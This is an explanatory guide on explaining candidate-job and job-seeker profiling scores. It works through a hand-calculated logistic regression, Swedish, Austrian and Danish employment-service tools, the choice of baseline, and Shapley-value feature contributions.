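# Explaining candidate-job scores to job seekers, caseworkers and recruiters: feature contributions, thresholds and reasons for exclusion

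## How candidates and jobs are scored, and who needs an explanation

A candidate-job score is a number, computed by software, that rates how well a person fits a vacancy. Employers and job platforms use these scores to sort applications. Public employment services, the state agencies that help unemployed people into work, compute a related score, which estimates how likely a job seeker is to find work within a set period. A fit score can determine who gets an interview, and a job-finding estimate can determine who gets a training place. Explaining either score means describing how the system calculated it, in a form that a particular reader can use.

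Software that scores candidates and jobs is now common. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. The OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services* reports that half of the public employment services in OECD countries use artificial intelligence, most commonly to match job seekers with vacancies. *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) found that 19 of 32 European services use it.

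### Matching systems and profiling tools

A matching system scores or ranks candidates for a vacancy, or vacancies for a candidate, but systems differ widely in what they compare. The research engine in *Foundation Models at Work* (2025), which imitates commercial tools, compares texts. It uses a language model called BERT to turn the job description and each candidate's profile into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Korea's public employment service runs a tool that checks a job seeker's profile against the job description and uses the person's past clicks to suggest similar vacancies, according to the OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence*. The vendor pymetrics had applicants play online games and scored them on how they played.

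A profiling tool predicts a job seeker's chance of finding work, without reference to a particular vacancy, and the employment service uses the prediction to allocate support. The United States introduced one in 1996 and Australia in 1998. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) compares the tools of eleven countries. It distinguishes statistical profiling from sorting job seekers by fixed rules, such as those based on age or length of unemployment, and from sorting by the judgement of a caseworker, the employee who advises the job seeker and decides on support.

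Most of the eleven tools predicted long-term unemployment, which meant about six months in some countries and twelve in others. The Austrian and Irish tools predicted a return to work instead. A high number was therefore bad news in Sweden and good news in Ireland, so anyone explaining such a number first has to say whether high is good or bad.

The models' inputs, called features, cover personal characteristics such as age, readiness for work (education, skills, health), motivation, and the state of the regional labour market. The Flemish service also used records of what job seekers clicked on its website. Six of the eleven countries used logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. Flanders used a random forest, which combines the output of many decision trees and has no short list of weights that a person could read. Studies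 by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions and by the Flemish service found that the choice of model made little difference to accuracy. This weakens the case for using a model that people can't interpret, at least for this task and kind of data.

### From data to decision

*Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) divides algorithmic hiring into sourcing (finding possible candidates), screening (narrowing the pool), selection and evaluation after hiring. Employers mostly use automated scoring early in this process, before any recruiter has dealt with the candidate in person.

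The scoring process at pymetrics is unusually well documented because Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games, and the software extracted features from their play. For each role, pymetrics had trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counted as "recommend" and a lower one as "do not recommend", and the employer decided what to do next. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. With about 2,400 applications per position, a hiring manager was unlikely to look at the low-scoring ones again.

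Training determines what a score means. A high pymetrics score meant that the applicant played the games like people who already held the job. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether those people did the job well.

Before scoring, many chains apply a hard filter, a rule that removes a candidate however well they would have scored. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers in 2025 and early 2026. Its *Key findings* describe yes/no "kill questions" at the start of the process about the right to work in the UK or a qualification the role requires. The engine in *Foundation Models at Work* also applies hard requirements first, then computes similarity scores for the remaining candidates. A candidate removed by a hard filter before scoring never gets a score, so an explanation of the scoring model cannot explain the rejection.

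After scoring, a cutoff determines the outcome. The cutoff may be a threshold, which is a fixed score at which the outcome changes, or a place in a ranking, as when a system forwards the ten most similar candidates. Under a ranking, the outcome depends on who else applied, so the same score can be enough when few people apply but too low when many do.

Profiling tools follow the same pattern. The most closely described is AMAS, which the Austrian employment service designed to sort its clients into three groups. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) sets out its rules. The tool estimated two probabilities from thirteen characteristics. A client with at least a 66% chance of three months' unsubsidised work in the next seven months went into the high group. One with less than a 25% chance of six months' work in the next two years went into the low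 group. Everyone else went into the middle group, where the service planned to concentrate its training and counselling. Whatever the probabilities, a client with a job offer always went into the high group, and nobody under 25 could go into the low group. Caseworkers made the final decision about a client's group.

AMAS never went into national use. The Austrian data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, and in September 2025 a federal court ruled it lawful because advisers could overrule the result. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the public employment service had to delete the project in 2020 and does not intend to revive it. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless presents the judgment as support for the tool's continued use.

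The human role in the final decision varies most. In Slovenia an engine proposes matches and a trained adviser completes each one. In the Netherlands the score determines when people get help. Those at high risk of prolonged unemployment see a counsellor early, while the others use online services and get an interview only if they are still out of work after six months. In 2019 Danish and Swedish caseworkers could ignore the profiling result, but Irish and Italian caseworkers had to use it. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many British employers are probably relying on automated decisions with no meaningful human involvement, even where they describe the tool as an aid. The employers volunteered to take part, so the finding can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole economy. Still, the claim that "a recruiter makes the final decision" needs checking before it goes into an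 explanation.

### Ana's score

Ana is an invented candidate for an invented vacancy, and the model that scores her is small enough to work through by hand. It is a logistic regression with four features:

z = −2.0 + 3.0 × share of required skills + 0.2 × years of experience − 0.05 × months since last job − 0.02 × commute in minutes

Ana has 60% of the required skills and four years of experience. She left her last job ten months ago and would travel 30 minutes to work.

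| Item | Weight | Ana's value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting constant | | | −2.0 |
| Share of required skills | 3.0 | 0.6 | +1.8 |
| Years of experience | 0.2 | 4 | +0.8 |
| Months since last job | −0.05 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Commute in minutes | −0.02 | 30 | −0.6 |
| Sum (z) | | | −0.5 |

The sum, z, is the log-odds that Ana is suitable. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, so Ana's negative value means she is less likely than not to be suitable. The model uses log-odds because a weighted sum can take any value, as log-odds can, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. It then converts the sum to a probability.

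Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of Ana's log-odds, −0.5, gives odds of 0.607. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds (0.607 / 1.607) gives a probability of 0.378, which is Ana's score. The threshold for this vacancy is 0.40, so the system leaves her off the shortlist.

An extra year of experience always adds 0.2 to the log-odds, but its effect on the converted probability depends on where the candidate starts. It raises a candidate at 0.500 to 0.550, but one at 0.953 only to 0.961. Telling both candidates that "each year of experience adds five percentage points" would therefore badly mislead the second. The products in the table are also not yet contributions, because explanation methods measure a feature's contribution against a baseline, which is a comparison person or group.

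A model of this type learns what counts as "suitable" from past cases that somebody has labelled. In job matching, the labels often come from recruiters, as Schellingerhout (2024) points out in *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*. If they do, 0.378 estimates how likely a recruiter would have been to mark Ana as suitable, not how well she would do the job.

### What each reader needs the explanation for

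Ana might want an explanation for three reasons, each requiring different information. If she suspects a mistake, she needs to see the values the system used. For example, if it recorded ten months since her last job but missed a short contract in that time, she can spot the error only if she sees the "10". If she wants to contest the outcome, she needs to know what part the score played, what the threshold was and whether anyone looked at her application. If she hopes to do better next time, she needs to know which changes within her reach would alter the result. A list of weights is a poor answer to that because it doesn't show which features she can change.

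Candidates often get much less information. Most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too vague to tell applicants how the employer processed their information. Some employers gave only general remarks about the tool or pointed to a supplier's policy. The OECD advises Bulgaria's employment agency to supplement the numerical score with the factors behind it, suitable support measures and vacancies in related occupations.

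Caseworkers and recruiters have to decide when to disagree with the system, and it helps them to know what it leaves out. Bulgaria's current profiling tool, for instance, uses only information from fixed categories and ignores free text, including counsellors' interview notes. A counsellor who doesn't know this may assume that the score already reflects the interview and not weigh it separately.

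Caseworkers who disagree with a model do not always improve on its predictions. Desiere and colleagues found two studies that compared profiling models with caseworkers. In a Swiss trial, caseworkers predicted how long people would stay unemployed less accurately than the model, which was right only about 60% of the time. In Sweden, the model caught more of the people at risk but also raised more false alarms, and the two made about the same number of errors overall. Both studies had design flaws, and neither shows how well a caseworker would do with a good explanation. They do suggest that an explanation should help its reader find the particular cases where the model has missed something, rather than make the reader more confident or more sceptical in general.

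Schellingerhout reaches a similar view about recruiters. He argues that most research on explanations tries to persuade people that the model is right, while recruiters apply their own expertise whatever the explanation, and their judgement may be better than the label the model learned from. He recommends supporting the recruiter's decision instead, with arguments the reader can trace to the CV or the vacancy.

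An explanation's content also has to change with the reader. *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2023) gives the example of a high salary, which may be a good reason for a candidate to look at a vacancy but is useless to the company because it would pay anyone else the same.

An auditor needs many scores at once, because even a perfect explanation of Ana's own score would not show her whether the system disadvantages a group. Across all the pymetrics applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is about 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold used in US guidelines to flag a possible problem. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found that the ratio fell below four-fifths, to the disadvantage of Black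 applicants, in about one in ten of the positions they could test.

### The model, the score and the decision

"Explain the result" can mean three things. Explaining the model means describing how it scores every candidate, for Ana's vacancy using the constant and the four weights. Explaining her score means showing how her own values led to 0.378. Explaining the decision means saying why she is not on the shortlist, including the effect of the threshold, any hard filter and anything a recruiter did or failed to do. If a recruiter reads Ana's CV and adds her by hand, the reason for the decision changes, but her score and its explanation stay the same.

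Under AMAS, a client's score and final group could differ. A 22-year-old with a 20% chance of work over two years scored in the low group, but the age rule moved them to the middle group, where they would have had access to far more help. A caseworker who explained only the score would not have explained why the client was in the middle group. At pymetrics, some employers saw two categories, others a red-yellow-green display and others five bands, so the same score could lead to different treatment depending on the employer.

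Sources disagree about what kind of model AMAS uses. Desiere and colleagues list it as a logistic regression, and the head of the Austrian service has spoken of its "regression calculations". Eppel and colleagues, who rebuilt the tool for their evaluation, write that the original contained no regression and instead grouped past clients by their combination of characteristics and calculated the share of each group that had found work. With a regression, a caseworker could use the weights to explain how much poor health lowers a client's score. Group shares have no weights to report, so an accurate explanation would be something like "of earlier clients with your combination of characteristics, 20% found lasting work within two years".

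## Write down how the decision is made before explaining it

The model is only one part of the decision, so whoever writes the explanation needs a record of the whole process from application to outcome, and should check each sentence of the explanation against it. The record needs six entries.

1. The data. List every feature, where it comes from and whether anyone verifies it. For an individual case, add the values the system held on the day.
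2. The hard filters. List them in the order they run, and note whether anyone looks at the people they remove.
3. The prediction. Name the outcome, the period it covers and the source of the past cases the model learned from. "Suitability" is too vague if the model learned from recruiters' shortlists.
4. The combination. Write out every rule that turns the score into a result, including rules that use other information about the person.
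5. The threshold. Give its value on the date of the decision, who set it and why. The reason may be evidence about who benefits, or it may be the number of places the budget allows.
6. The override. Name who may depart from the result, in which direction, and whose approval they need.

A colleague can test the record by using it to work out the outcomes of a few past cases. For Ana, the colleague would have the constant, the four weights, her four values and the threshold of 0.40, and should get a score of 0.378 and the outcome "not on the shortlist". If the score comes from a large neural network, which nobody can work through by hand, the colleague can start from the score and follow the remaining steps. If the result differs from the actual outcome, the record is missing a rule or contains a wrong one.

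The record also separates the reasons for a score from the reasons for a decision. The reasons for a score are always features, but the reason for a decision may also be a threshold, a filter or a caseworker's choice. The Swedish public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, mixed the two in its letters to job seekers, so a letter could give someone a reason that had worked against the decision it was meant to explain.

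### How the Swedish tool reached a result

In 2020 the agency launched Prepare and Match (*Rusta och matcha*), a programme in which private providers coach job seekers. It is meant for people who need some help but have a fair chance of finding work with it. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) reconstructs how the agency's profiling tool selected participants and compares that process with the letters that explained it.

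The tool's first part was a neural network, a model whose layers of calculations are too complex for a person to follow. The agency trained it on 1.1 million profiles collected over ten years, each describing one job seeker at one moment. The network used 26 variables to estimate the probabilities of 14 future employment statuses. The agency added the probabilities of the two statuses that covered permanent, fixed-term and part-time work within six months, and treated the sum as the person's chance of finding a job.

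Rambjer (2025), who studied the tool using the agency's data and internal documents, warns in *Prediction versus Discretion* against reading that sum as a probability. Adding two probabilities gives the chance of either outcome only if the two can't both happen, and a person might take a part-time job and then a full-time one within the same six months. The training records were also incomplete. When the agency checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained notes about jobs or studies missing from its registers. A precise third entry for this tool would therefore be "a score based on recorded moves into full-time or part-time work within six months" rather than "your chance of getting a job".

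The second part of the tool was a rule that combined the score with the number of days the person had been unemployed. It had three possible results: too near to the job market, suitable for Prepare and Match, or too far away. Rambjer gives the cutoffs for 2022. Until 7 September, anyone unemployed for up to 250 days with a score above 0.2 got a recommendation to search independently. Anyone below 0.2 got a recommendation for intensive support, such as training. Only after 250 days could the tool recommend the kind of coaching that Prepare and Match offers, and from then on the cutoff rose with time. On 8 September the agency shortened the 250 days to 180. A job seeker on day 200 could not have got a recommendation for the programme on the Wednesday and could have got one on the Thursday, with the same score and the same history. (Some groups with weak ties to the labour market, such as newly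 arrived immigrants, had looser limits.)

The agency's reasons for setting the limits where it did had little to do with any individual. According to Berman, the agency adjusted them to find the people most likely to benefit while also meeting volume goals tied to its budget. Arbetsförmedlingen (2023), the agency's final report to the government on its reformed services, explains that providers earn most of their money from results, so the people the agency refers must have some likelihood of producing one. "Too far away from the job market" therefore partly meant that a person was too unlikely to produce a result that providers would be paid for.

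In 2022, caseworkers needed a committee's approval to override the tool's advice against placing someone in the programme, and the agency strongly discouraged turning down a positive recommendation. Caseworkers saw the recommended category and ten ranked factors, but no score. Some told evaluators that they couldn't work out what had been decisive when the answer was no. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (de Fine Licht, Berman and Carlsson, 2024) found that the agency's management also lacked a comprehensive technical understanding of the system. Without that understanding, an organisation can't fill in the six entries, and a better explanation method won't help.

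### The letter and the 50-year-old

A job seeker who got a place received a letter with a short rationale. In Berman's example, the agency wrote that it had compared the person's information with statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market", and that a supervisor at one of the providers would give the best help. It then listed the factors that it said had contributed most in the person's case: unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. People refused a place got a written rationale only if they asked for one.

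Software filled in this text from a template, and the agency told caseworkers not to change it, although a caseworker signed the letter. The letter always listed unemployment duration first. The agency ranked the remaining factors with LIME, a post hoc method that approximates the model around one case with a simpler model. LIME examined only the neural network, so those factors were at best reasons for the score, but the letter presented them as reasons for the decision.

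Berman shows the consequence with a hypothetical 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated job chance of 40%. The rule classes this person as too near to the job market, so they don't get a place in the programme. If age lowered the estimate considerably, LIME ranks age high because it made a large difference to the score, and age goes into the letter. The reader learns that age contributed to an assessment of "too near" and will naturally conclude that being 50 raised their estimated job chance. In fact, age lowered it and moved them towards getting support, but two weeks of unemployment and a fairly high remaining score outweighed that effect.

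Under the 2022 cutoffs Rambjer reports, a person two weeks into unemployment could not get a recommendation for Prepare and Match at any score, unless one of the looser limits applied. A score of 0.4 led to independent search. If age had lowered it below 0.2, the result would have been intensive support. So if this person asks why they didn't get into the programme, the answer is the 250-day rule, which the letter didn't mention, and not their age.

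Always putting unemployment duration first happens to suit this case, but it fails in others. Berman points out that duration affects the outcome less as the spell gets longer, so the estimated job chance probably matters more for someone who has been out of work for years. Because every letter put duration first regardless of the person's circumstances, the phrase "in your case" was untrue of that factor.

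A bare list of factors also gives the reader nothing to dispute. Berman contrasts it with the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's model wording for cutting a disability payment, which sets out the rule (work capacity must have fallen by at least half), the facts (the recipient has worked 24 hours a week since January, so more than half-time for over three months) and the conclusion. The recipient can reply that the hours are wrong, or that three months of work don't prove a lasting recovery. Someone who reads only "your city of residence" can't tell which city was on file, whether it helped or hurt them, or whether moving would change anything.

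### What Berman's rewrite gains and gives up

Berman proposes new wording for a positive decision. It states that a statistical tool uses many factors to estimate the person's need for support, that this estimate and the agency's enrolment criteria place job seekers in one of three categories, and that this person is in the "suitable" category. The caseworker then adds a sentence of agreement. The table compares both versions with the record.

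| Entry | The tool in 2022 | Original letter | Berman's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 26 variables | Four factors by name, without values | "a large number of factors" |
| Filters | Eligibility criteria, such as no job or studies starting within 90 days | Absent | Absent |
| Prediction | Full-time or part-time work within six months | "how near you are to the job market" | "your need for support" |
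| Combination | Score and days unemployed together determine the category | Absent | Three categories, but no rule |
| Threshold | Set by the agency, partly to meet volume goals | Absent | "the agency's current enrolment criteria" |
| Override | Committee approval for a place against the tool's advice | "We" made the assessment | "I agree with this assessment" |

The rewrite mainly improves accuracy about who did what. A job seeker can now see that a tool sorted people into categories, that the agency controls the criteria and that a named employee endorsed the result. Berman intends the text only for cases in which the caseworker actually agrees, so the agency would need different wording for an override. The rewrite also drops the suggestion that statistics had shown the programme to be the best one for that person. The network estimated people's chances of finding work and did not compare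 programmes.

The new letter is true, whereas the old one was partly false, but it has lost almost all the detail about the individual and is nearly the same for everybody. Berman leaves out the factors because he considers LIME's ranking too unreliable for a formal decision. He leaves out the job chance because an estimate that doesn't fully account for the length of unemployment is easy to misread; he compares it to a dementia risk calculated without the patient's age. Both reasons are fair, but the 50-year-old would learn no more from the new letter than from the old one about what to correct or contest.

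In this case, a letter based on the 2022 rules could have explained the decision without LIME: "You have been unemployed for 14 days. Under our current rules, people in your situation can join Prepare and Match after 250 days at the earliest." These facts come from the case file and the rule book, and the reader can check the number of days and question the rule. Berman notes that the part of the system after the neural network is easy to interpret, since it has only two inputs and each always pushes the result in the same direction. He leaves open how much of its enrolment criteria an agency should disclose.

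His more ambitious proposals would change the tool itself. If the model also included the length of unemployment, a single number would be enough. A letter could then give both the score and the thresholds, for example by saying that the person's need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and that the programme currently accepts people who score from 3 to 7. If the agency also replaced the neural network with a simpler model, the letter could give true reasons for the score, taken directly from the calculation.

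In the agency's own comparison, a small decision tree combined with six linear models classified 74% of cases correctly, compared with 68% for its neural network and 66% for a linear model. The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well, but for this task the opaque neural network had no accuracy advantage that could justify the trouble it caused in the letters.

Denmark had gone further, with a decision tree of five variables that fits on a page as a flowchart. The tree assigned an 83% risk of continued unemployment to any job seeker who was not confident of finding work soon, whatever their other answers. The record of a model this simple can also serve as its explanation. Poland's tool, which gave points for each answer to 24 questions, would have been just as easy to explain, but Poland kept the points secret.

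### What has changed since 2023

Arbetsförmedlingen replaced both the programme and the tool in April 2023, and Berman's analysis covers only the first version. According to the agency, the new model includes the length of registration as a variable, which Berman would also recommend. Thresholds still divide job seekers into groups, and people in the programme are now placed in level A, B or C, which determines what the provider earns.

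The prediction has also changed, from a person's chance of finding work to their chance of finding work without the effect of any programme. *SPES's Job Seeker Profiling* (Helgesson, 2024), written by an analyst at the agency, describes the new model as a survival model. It divides time into intervals and uses the person's characteristics at the start of each one to estimate their chance of finding work during it. A model that looks only at the start and end of a period can't separate a person's own prospects from the effect of help they received in between, or of time a course kept them from searching. An explanation written for the old tool would therefore be wrong for the new one, even if every other rule had stayed the same. Helgesson reports an accuracy of 76% for the new model, and of 74.9% in a comparison where the old model reached 68%.

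The switch affected people immediately. Arbetsförmedlingen reports that many who had spent six months in the old programme were not judged able to benefit from the new one. By then they had been registered for longer, their circumstances may have changed, and the new tool gave different results from the old one. Explaining such a refusal only by the person's features would have left out the change of model, so each entry in the record needs a date.

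Formally, caseworkers have more say. The agency's instructions now make the tool's result one part of an overall assessment, and the caseworker decides whether to refer the person to the programme, whatever the tool recommends. However, the caseworker can't change the provider's payment level, according to Helgesson. Caseworkers still see a yes or no with the most important factors behind it.

The tool was still in use in February 2025, when Arbetsförmedlingen's *Betygsmodellen i Rusta och matcha* (2025) described a similar model for rating providers. The public explanation has also changed, with mixed results. An earlier web page, Arbetsförmedlingen's *How we assess how quickly you can get a job*, listed the postcode among the data and said that a long registration indicates a greater distance from the labour market. Arbetsförmedlingen's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match*,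 which was online in August 2026, lists the municipality but not the postcode, and calls the tool's recommendation one component of the officer's assessment. It no longer says which way any factor affects the assessment. Neither page mentions the thresholds.

The agency's public page doesn't reproduce a current letter, so it is unclear whether the agency has rewritten its letters. The new model would remove one fault, because a ranking of factors can now treat the length of registration like any other feature. That alone would not fix the 50-year-old's letter, because a letter that names factors without their direction can still give age as a reason for "too near" when age made that result less likely.

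Standard wording has caused trouble elsewhere in the agency. Caseworkers who remove someone from the register must choose one of eight preset reasons, which they can add to but not rewrite. *Arbetsförmedlingen kritiseras för bristande utformning och motivering av ett beslut om avregistrering*, a ruling by Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO), found a clear risk that such reasons will be misleading or wrong. An inspection in May 2025 then found that several types of decision existed in two versions, one for the person and one for internal use. JO's *Arbetsförmedlingen får mycket allvarlig kritik för myndighetens arbetssätt* severely criticised this practice. The summaries of these rulings don't mention Prepare and Match, but the second suggests that any service that keeps a record of its decisions should give the same reasons, word for word, in the file and in the letter.

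## Show what each feature contributed to the score

Once the record shows where the score enters the decision, the score can be divided among its features. How reliable that division is depends on the model. A logistic regression or small decision tree can be explained with the same amounts or conditions that produced the score. A neural network or large random forest needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced the score. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its output. One copied accurately from a readable model is faithful, but a post hoc explanation needs to be checked.

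### Try a readable model first

The Swedish agency had found a simpler model that predicted better than its neural network. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) made a similar comparison on about a million Swiss unemployment records from 2014 to 2019. Each record had 57 features, including age, previous income, language skills and the industry of the last employer. The models predicted who would draw unemployment benefit in each of the first twelve months. Räz trained each model on one year's records and tested it on the next year's, because an employment service can only train a model on past records.

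His measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

| Model | Directly readable | AUC, 2015–2018 | AUC, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme gradient boosting | No | 0.7697–0.7750 | 0.7619 |
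| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 0.7607–0.7681 | 0.7593 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.7443–0.7523 | 0.7589 |
| Gradient boosting | No | 0.7670–0.7721 | 0.7504 |
| Random forest | No | 0.7490–0.7565 | 0.7435 |

In 2019 the best opaque model correctly ordered about 762 of every 1,000 such pairs, and the explainable boosting machine about 759. In the earlier years the gap never exceeded 9 pairs per 1,000. The case for logistic regression is weaker because it trailed the best model by more than 20 pairs per 1,000 in each of the four earlier years, though it nearly caught up in 2019 for reasons Räz could not identify. He also warns that some features may contain information about the outcome, which would inflate every model's results, but he expects the models' ranking to stay the same.

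An explainable boosting machine works much like Ana's logistic regression, except that it replaces each fixed weight with a curve learned from the data and adds terms for some pairs of features:

log-odds = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for pairs

Anyone can plot a feature's curve and read off what a person's value contributed to the score. In the Swiss data, the smoothed curve for insured income rises up to about 4,000 francs, falls between 4,000 and 6,000, and rises again above that. A logistic regression with one weight for income could only have fitted a straight line.

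The original curves also had sudden spikes, which an expert on the data judged to be artefacts. If a job seeker's income fell on a spike, the contribution shown would accurately reflect the model but be impossible to justify, since people earning slightly more or less would get a very different one. Räz smoothed the curves, which reduced the AUC modestly. The same fault could have gone unnoticed in an opaque model.

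Other studies suggest that a readable model is worth trying, but may not always be accurate enough. Tran (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Job Recommendation Systems*, found that explainable boosting machines matched a more complex model on data from the job site CareerBuilder. But Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, found that random forests did substantially better than logistic regression when they used answers to a psychometric questionnaire to predict which workers at three large employers in Mexico would stay beyond 90 days. They did not try an explainable boosting machine, so it is unknown how much of the gap one could have closed.

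A readable model can also predict poorly. The Catalan employment service scores job seekers' employability from 0 to 139 by adding up points for skills, experience and occupation, using weights its staff chose by intuition. *From rules to forests* (Junquera and Kern, 2025) found that machine-learning models predicted long-term unemployment better than the service's rules, with a random forest doing particularly well. The comparison is slightly unfair to the service, which never explicitly presented the points as a prediction. But the rules left out earlier spells of unemployment, and a readable model could have included those and learned its weights from data.

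The sensible course is to train a readable model and an opaque one on the same records, test both on data from a later year, and accept the opaque model only if it performs better by enough to change important decisions.

### What the Danish tree could explain

Denmark's profiling tool was a decision tree with five variables, about as readable as such a tool can be. An algorithm built it by searching past cases for the factor that most reduced uncertainty about who would stay unemployed for over six months. That factor was the job seeker's own estimate of how soon they would find work. The algorithm then looked for the factor that helped most in combination with the first, and so on, leaving out any that added little.

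A decision tree's explanation is the path of conditions that leads to the score. In an example from *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a person's risk is 64% because they expect to find work within six months, immigrated from a non-Western country and are over 56. The person meets all three conditions, and the model used all three to reach the score. The path doesn't divide the 64% among them, so it gives no feature contributions and needs no baseline.

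Because the tree was small, outsiders could dispute a particular branch and the number of people on it. The Danish Institute for Human Rights complained to the country's equal treatment board about the use of "origin", which combined where people and their parents were born. Ligebehandlingsnævnet (2022), the board's decision, records that the tool rated 20.4% of newly unemployed people as at risk, and that the institute said 9.2% were in that group because of their origin. The agency replied that the institute had drawn the tree wrongly, because the 9.2% also included people who had said they didn't know when they would find work. The board rejected the complaint. If the tool had been a neural network, the two sides would first have had to agree on an approximation of it.

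The agency's own summaries were less dependable than the tree. According to the complaint, Institut for Menneskerettigheder's *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2020), the agency's September 2019 guide put descendants of Western immigrants in the low-risk group. A January 2020 note, which the board quotes, put them among those at risk. The agency had updated the tool in between, so both descriptions may have been right when written, but a reader would need a dated copy of the tree to check.

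Job seekers never saw the tree, so its readability didn't help them. After filling in a questionnaire, they received a receipt that told them only whether they belonged to the risk group. One of them, a Danish citizen who had studied political science, told journalists that they couldn't understand why this was relevant to them. In February 2022 the employment minister told parliament that the tool's statistical part would close (Beskæftigelses- og ligestillingsministeren's *Profilafklaringsværktøjet* (2022)). An internal study had found that caseworkers mostly used the questionnaire answers rather than the risk rating, and that some job seekers didn't realise the tool had rated them at all.

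### Name the baseline

Ana's model is readable too, but listing its products (each feature's weight times its value) is not enough to explain her score. Her 30-minute commute gets −0.6, only 0.1 lower than the −0.5 for the average applicant for this vacancy, who travels 25 minutes. But the commute is also her largest negative product, ahead of the −0.5 for the gap since her last job, so a list of products would make it look like her main problem.

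To find what sets Ana apart, subtract the baseline's value from hers before multiplying:

contribution = weight × (Ana's value − baseline value)

The table does this twice, first against the average applicant for the vacancy and then against a typical long-term job seeker.

| Feature | Ana | Average applicant | Contribution | Long-term job seeker | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of required skills | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
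| Years of experience | 4 | 5 | −0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Months since last job | 10 | 4 | −0.3 | 14 | +0.2 |
| Commute in minutes | 30 | 25 | −0.1 | 30 | 0 |
| Sum of contributions | | | −0.9 | | +0.5 |
| Log-odds (z) | −0.5 | 0.4 | | −1.0 | |

Both sets are correct, and both give Ana's log-odds of −0.5 (0.4 − 0.9 in the first, −1.0 + 0.5 in the second). But her skills and her ten-month gap count against her in the first set and for her in the second, although neither Ana nor the model has changed. A display that tells her "your skills lowered your score" is incomplete without "compared with the average applicant for this vacancy".

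The zeros are also easy to misread. When Ana is compared with long-term job seekers, her experience contributes nothing because they also have four years of it. The model still adds 0.2 for every year, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from the zero that experience doesn't matter to this employer.

Which baseline to use depends on what the reader wants to know. Ana wants to know why others made the shortlist and she didn't, so she needs a comparison with the people who applied for the same job. A caseworker deciding which of many long-term clients to put forward may learn more from the second baseline. Whoever designs the display should choose the baseline before looking at individual results, because an employer who can choose it case by case can make almost any feature look favourable. Software for post hoc methods often takes its baseline from whatever sample of records a developer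 supplies, so the developer may choose one without noticing.

### Shapley values: average over the order

Subtraction works for Ana's log-odds because each feature adds the same amount regardless of the others. In a random forest, a licence may raise the score a lot for candidates with experience and not at all for the rest. Each feature's apparent contribution then depends on the order in which the features are counted. Shapley values, which come from game theory as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, average each feature's contribution over all orders. SHAP is the family of methods that applies them to models. The procedure for one person is as follows.

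1. Start with every feature at its baseline value and note the model's output.
2. Replace the baseline values with the person's own, one feature at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the features.
4. Average the changes recorded for each feature. That average is its contribution.

Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have the person's values and the others have baseline values. With n features, the contribution of feature j is

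φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. If the baseline is a population instead of one person, v(S) is an average over its members.

Ana differs from the typical long-term job seeker only in her skills and the gap since her last job, so these features can be added in just two orders. On the probability scale, the baseline score is 26.9%. Adding her skills first raises it to 33.2%, and adding her gap then raises it to 37.8%. In the other order, her gap raises it to 31.0% and her skills then raise it to 37.8%. Her skills therefore contribute 6.3 points in one order and 6.8 in the other, an average of 6.5. Her gap contributes 4.6 or 4.1 points, an average of 4.3. Apart from rounding,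 the two averages add up to the 10.9-point difference between the baseline score and hers.

If we apply the same procedure with the average applicant, who scores 59.9%, as the baseline, skills lower her score by 7.4 points, the gap by 7.4, experience by 4.9 and the commute by 2.4. Together they lower it by 22.1 points, from 59.9% to 37.8%.

The order makes little difference for Ana because her scores stay near the middle of the scale, but it can make a large difference near the ends. Suppose the baseline score is 95.3% and each of two features lowers the log-odds by 1.5. Either feature alone would lower the score by 13.5 points, but both together would lower it by 45.3. If a developer converted each log-odds contribution to points separately, the bars would account for only 27 of those 45.3 points. Shapley values computed on the probability scale give each feature about 22.6 points, so the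 bars add up to the full drop.

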